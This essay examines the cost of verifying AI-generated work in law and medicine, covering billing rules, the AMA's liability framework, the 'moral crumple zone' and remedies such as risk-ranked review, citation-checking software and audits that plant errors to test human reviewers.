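In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in Auckland, argues that AI is often worth very little to lawyers once they count the cost of checking its work. Yuvaraj reasons that generative AI produces text without any built-in link to the facts, and users can't see how it reached an answer. Lawyers owe courts and clients accuracy, so they have to verify whatever it produces. The tool's net value is its savings minus the cost of verification, according to Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, which quotes the paper. The paradox is that savings and verification costs tend to rise together, because lawyers who trust AI with more important work have more reason to check it.

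In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) calls this a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts.

Consider a brief that would take ten hours to research and write by hand. An AI tool drafts it in 15 minutes, with 40 citations. The lawyer then spends ten minutes on each citation, finding the case, reading the relevant part and comparing it with the draft. The whole job takes 6 hours 55 minutes, a saving of about three hours. The result depends heavily on how long each check takes:

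| Minutes per citation | Total time with AI | Compared with ten hours by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 h 35 min | 6 h 25 min saved |
| 10 | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 5 min saved |
| 15 | 10 h 15 min | 15 min lost |
| 20 | 13 h 35 min | 3 h 35 min lost |

Above the Law's example, in which checking 25 citations takes eight hours or more (at least 19 minutes each), is close to the bottom row.

These totals cover only the cases in the draft. The ten hours of work by hand include a search for contrary authority, which a lawyer with an AI draft still has to do. If that search takes three hours, the saving on the brief falls to five minutes.

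Newer models may also give lawyers more to check. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts. The newer models put more citations in each document and drew on less familiar cases. If the brief had 60 citations and each took ten minutes to check, it would take longer to produce with AI than without it. The lawyer could save time by deleting the weaker citations instead of checking them.

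Critics object that Yuvaraj has no data on how lawyers spend their time. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a response on the Canadian legal website Slaw, adds that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing, and that lawyers have always had to check other people's work. It also claims that many litigators already cite cases they haven't read. A reader commented in reply that a lawyer can lose a lot of time looking for a case that doesn't exist, and that checking also includes finding what the AI left out.

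The critique gives no timings either. The best evidence against a strong version of the paradox is the randomized trial in which AI greatly raised law students' productivity on most tasks. But some of the students' work contained hallucinations, so full verification would have reduced those gains.

Yuvaraj's argument is convincing for court briefs, but it is also weak for much of the other writing that lawyers do. Checking time depends on how many claims a document contains and how long each takes to verify, and neither has to rise because the tool drafts faster. A letter rescheduling a meeting, for example, takes seconds to check. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to check, from core legal work, which takes a lot.

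Even for a brief, a lawyer can save time by doing the work in a different order. Suppose five of the ten hours are research and five are writing. The lawyer does the research by hand, reading the cases and looking for contrary ones, and then has the AI draft from those cases alone. If it takes 90 minutes to check that the draft describes them correctly, the job takes 6 hours 45 minutes. That saves slightly more time than the first method, and the lawyer has already searched for missing authority. Williams lists using the tool only for the parts a lawyer can verify as one option when checking takes a lot of time. The others are to decline the task, do it without the tool, verify everything despite the time required, or verify what is practical and accept the remaining risk.

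### How long do clinicians spend on AI drafts?

Researchers have timed clinicians who use AI drafts, but the timings don't separate checking from other reading and editing. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors at a California health system spent about 22% more time reading when they had AI drafts. Their replies were about 18% longer, and the time they took to reply did not change. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found no change in the time clinicians at Stanford spent on messages, though they reported less burden and burnout.

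The results for AI scribes are somewhat better. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the usual methods, and the other made no clear difference.

That saving already includes whatever review the doctors did. On a five-minute note, 9.5% is about half a minute. A doctor who read the transcript of a 15-minute visit to find omissions would need several minutes more, so using the scribe would take longer than writing the note without it. The problem Yuvaraj raised about lawyers applies here too, since a modest saving may exist only because the review is quick.

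An AI scribe can be worthwhile even if it saves no time. Doctors may look at their patients more during the visit, and editing may tire them less than typing. But a hospital that buys a scribe so that doctors can see more patients is planning to fill time that doctors might need for careful review.

### What may a lawyer charge for checking?

Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to enter the facts into an AI tool that drafts a pleading may bill for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Lawyers generally can't charge a client for learning to use a tool that they will also use for other clients.

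The New York State Bar Association's Guideline 5A covers fees and expenses. New York's binding rule prohibits excessive fees, so a lawyer who spends seven hours on a brief and bills for ten breaks the rule whether or not AI was used.

At $400 an hour, the ten-hour brief would cost the client $4,000 without AI. With AI, and ten minutes to check each citation, it would cost about $2,767, of which $2,667 (96%) is for checking. The client would save almost a third. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes clients across the profession resisting hourly charges for AI-drafted work while checking becomes the main use of a lawyer's time.

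Hourly billing gives the lawyer a financial reason to check thoroughly, and perhaps to check more than necessary. But if the client agrees to pay for only two hours of review, the lawyer has to do the other 4 hours 40 minutes unpaid, persuade the client to pay for it, or skip some of the checks. The duty to verify citations stays the same whatever the client pays. A lawyer could avoid this dispute by explaining at the start that the price of a cheaper draft includes several hours of checking.

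A lawyer who charges a flat fee earns the same amount however long the work takes. If the lawyer charges $3,000 for the brief and skips the checking, that frees up more than six hours for other paying work. A flat fee therefore weakens the motive to check, though it also removes the client's reason to complain about each hour.

Opinion 512 warns that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. Virginia's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 is more generous to lawyers and treats time as only one factor in whether a fee is reasonable. Virginia's approach is better for verification, because a lawyer who had to lower the fee in line with the 15-minute draft would have nothing left to pay for the checking. A sensible flat fee would cover both drafting and review.

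Doctors have a similar problem. Insurers often pay by the visit, so a doctor who spends five extra minutes checking a note against the transcript usually earns nothing more for it.

Penalties could in theory correct these motives. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because they stand to lose more by not checking than by checking. That may be true of lawyers who fear suspension or the loss of a major client. It is doubtful for lawyers who risk only an ordinary fine, which probably costs them far less than $2,667 on average once the chance of getting caught is counted.

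Clients may also save less than they expect. Chang (2026), in *AI Legal Labor and the Jevons Paradox*, predicts that people will come to expect the thoroughness that AI makes possible, so the time saved would go into better work rather than lower bills. The title refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. A report discussed on a Lawfare podcast lists three obstacles to cheaper legal services: the need for human oversight, the rules against practicing law without a license, and the tendency of opponents in a lawsuit to match each other's efforts.

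### Who should answer when review fails?

The FSMB's 2024 report holds doctors responsible even for tools their employers chose. The AMA objected almost immediately. *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024) reports that the AMA's president at the time, Jesse Ehrenfeld, argued for "shared liability" and said responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, told Payne that some liability should fall on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly, and also pointed to developers.

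On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a liability framework that develops this position by giving doctors, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarizes its main argument that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, says the framework builds on the AMA's recent guidance on how organizations should govern clinical AI. The AMA has also published a report on accountability, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*.

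The AMA framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Such a clause makes one party pay claims brought against the other. If a hospital agreed to indemnify a vendor and a patient won a lawsuit over the vendor's faulty software, the hospital would pay.

In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to put much of this into effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the laws would protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. An organization that required staff to use a particular product would be responsible if that use led to a harmful error.

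Three hypothetical errors show how the AMA's approach could work. First, an AI scribe records an examination that the doctor never performed. The doctor was in the room and could have deleted the line, so should answer for it. Second, a hospital connects its AI system to the wrong laboratory feed, and the system recommends a drug based on last year's kidney test. The recommendation looks plausible, and the doctor may have no practical way to see which result the system used. The hospital is best placed to prevent this error. Third, a developer's update makes the system miss one type of fracture in every hospital that uses it. No single doctor would see enough cases to notice the pattern, but the developer could have tested for it.

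However, the phrase "as intended" could defeat the purpose of the proposed protection. A vendor can write in its instructions that a doctor must independently verify every output. A doctor who then misses an error hasn't used the product as intended, and so loses the protection in the very situation the AMA designed it for. Bettelheim describes a similar wrongful death case in Alabama, where the developer of software that screened patients for heart abnormalities avoided liability because the licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. To protect doctors, a law would need to make liability depend on whether a reasonable doctor could have caught the error, whatever the vendor's instructions said.

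The AMA represents doctors, so its proposals favor them. Other groups also want someone else to carry the burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, opposes added monitoring that isn't based on a product's actual risk. The Food and Drug Administration is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices, but much of the AI in health care doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

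*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk and not a random glitch, which changes the analysis of liability. Developers therefore can't easily claim that hallucinations surprise them. The argument also works against professionals, because a lawyer who cites an invented case without checking it has a weaker excuse if everyone knows that the tool can invent cases.

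The federation and the AMA disagree less than they appear to, because they address different consequences. A medical board decides whether a doctor is fit to practice, and a court decides who must pay an injured patient. A state could make the hospital pay for harm caused by the wrong laboratory feed and still let the board discipline a doctor who ignored obvious signs that the recommendation was wrong. They do disagree when the doctor had no such signs. The federation would still hold the doctor accountable for the harm, but it is hard to see what discipline would achieve.

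### The person in the "moral crumple zone"

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how a person can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Official and popular accounts focused on the mistakes of operators and pilots, although the design of the systems had made those mistakes more likely.

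The Alabama licensing agreement fits her description closely, because a sentence about who makes the final decision helped protect the company. So does the nurse who must follow a sepsis alert unless a doctor approves an override. A lawyer who chose ChatGPT, ignored well-known warnings and filed its citations without reading them does not fit, because that lawyer controlled every step.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting the algorithm's errors. The policies also make flawed software seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the software works.

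Green wrote about governments, but a legal case illustrates the first flaw. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi that Williams describes, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently but did not specify how much checking the tool and task needed. One of the firm's lawyers still filed documents with hallucinations, and the court ordered training.

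Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the justification. A hospital could hold itself to the same standard of justification and evidence without new legislation. Before letting doctors send AI-drafted messages, it would test whether its own doctors catch errors in them. If they missed two-thirds of the errors, as doctors did in one experiment, the hospital would have to redesign the review or drop the tool.

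### Why a person should still answer

Clients and patients need someone who can explain a decision and face consequences for it. In Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026), the lawyer Cathy Gellis argues that clients hire lawyers for their judgment and that lawyers must remain accountable to them for it. She writes that an autonomous AI could perhaps one day take the bar exam and be accountable too, but that no such AI exists yet.

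*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) adds that a system's checks on its own work address correctness but not accountability. Even if those checks were perfect, high-stakes fields would still need a person who understood the content and accepted responsibility for its use. This reason for human review holds even if reviewers catch few errors. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis even if the software is right more often than the doctor.

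Personal responsibility also makes it easier for an injured patient to seek compensation. The patient knows the doctor's name but may not know which companies supplied the model, the software, the data connection and the hospital's settings. If each company could blame the others, the patient might wait years for compensation. States could address this by letting the patient claim first from the doctor's or hospital's insurer, which could then recover the money from whichever company was at fault.

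The case for holding professionals responsible for reviewing AI output is strongest when they can refuse the tool. A lawyer who can't verify an AI-written brief can write it without AI, and the threat of discipline is a reason to do so. Most nurses and many employed doctors can't refuse. For professionals who can, refusing could also become risky. Cohen told Payne that a doctor's lawyer would not want a jury to hear that the doctor had ignored several alerts that could have saved the patient. Doctors may therefore be blamed for ignoring a correct alert as well as for following a wrong one.

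A fair approach would hold professionals responsible for what they could reasonably have noticed or refused, and organizations responsible for the tools they imposed and the review time they didn't allow. The AMA's position on mandatory tools is a good start, but it offers little help when use is voluntary but pressured, as when a clinic makes an AI scribe optional but schedules visits so tightly that doctors can't manage without one.

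### Which remedies would make review work better?

Professionals can divide their review time by risk. Suppose a doctor has an hour to review 100 drafted messages. Splitting the time equally allows 36 seconds for each. The doctor could instead spend three minutes on each of the ten that concern drug doses or new symptoms and 20 seconds on each of the other 90. This also takes an hour, but half of it goes to the ten messages in which a mistake would probably do the most harm.

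Williams identifies a weakness in this approach: nobody has good evidence about where particular legal tools fail on particular tasks. Professionals can still rank work by how much harm an error would do, which doesn't require knowing the error rate. Sorting patients' messages is harder, because a question about a sore knee can look routine to someone who doesn't know that the patient takes warfarin. Any system that sorts messages therefore needs to check the patient's medication list as well as the message. A low risk ranking also doesn't excuse a lawyer from checking every citation in a court filing.

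Liu and colleagues tested citation-checking software and found a trade-off between the two strongest systems. GPT-5, working as an agent, found most of the planted errors but raised many false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, was right in 76% of its warnings but found only 63% of the errors.

If a checker like the second one flagged four of the brief's 40 citations, a lawyer who read only those four would cut checking time from 400 minutes to 40. But based on the test's figures, more than a third of the errors would remain. The software is safer as a second check after the lawyer has finished. The researchers' agent also caught more than ten citation errors that people had made in briefs filed before 2022.

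These tools are also limited by gaps in their access to legal databases. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, did not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two-thirds. Wider free access to court decisions would help these tools, as well as small firms and unrepresented people who can't afford a commercial subscription. In Canada, a free national database already lets anyone look up most recent decisions.

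**Testing by organizations.** A hospital or large firm can test a tool on its own work before anyone relies on it, which few individuals have time to do. But Williams warns that private pilot tests are small, quickly out of date and rarely shared, so each organization repeats the work. New York's access-to-justice guidance tells legal aid groups to measure their own error rates, though they have less money and expertise than almost anyone else in the legal system.

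Computer scientists, with lawyers' help, solved this problem for software that sorts documents in discovery, and courts accepted the results. That problem was easier because the software sorted a fixed set of documents, people could label a sample at reasonable cost, and an acceptable error rate was a meaningful standard. Legal arguments are harder to test because they have no fixed set of right answers. Bar associations could still pool test results for narrower tasks, such as summarizing leases, and record the software version each time. But even if a sample of 60 summaries contained no errors, the true error rate could be nearly 5%.

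The AMA similarly wants AI agents in medicine to earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026).

An organization can also audit its reviewers by planting known errors among real drafts and counting how many they catch. Airport security does this by showing screeners images of weapons in bags that contain none. A clinic would have to keep planted messages from reaching patients, for example by having the system block them when the doctor presses "send".

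Ordinary records can't replace a test with planted errors. Williams points out that a high rate of unedited drafts may mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. The clinic can tell which by planting errors, because it knows that those drafts are wrong.

Suppose 20 doctors each receive ten planted errors over three months and together miss 80 of the 200. The clinic's miss rate is 40%, with a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points, which is precise enough to compare two ways of organizing the review. For a single doctor who missed four of ten, the margin is about 30 points, so it would be unfair to rank or punish individuals on those results.

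Each error planted in an audit takes up a doctor's time, and doctors who expect tests may become more careful for a while and then relax when the tests stop. A small, permanent program would probably work better than an annual one. It would also counteract the boredom of reviewing drafts from an accurate tool, because reviewers would find errors more often.

The results could also help settle who is to blame. If most of a clinic's doctors missed the same planted mistake, a medical board would struggle to show that one doctor who missed a similar real mistake had fallen below the standard of care. The clinic would then have to explain why it kept relying on a review it knew didn't work.
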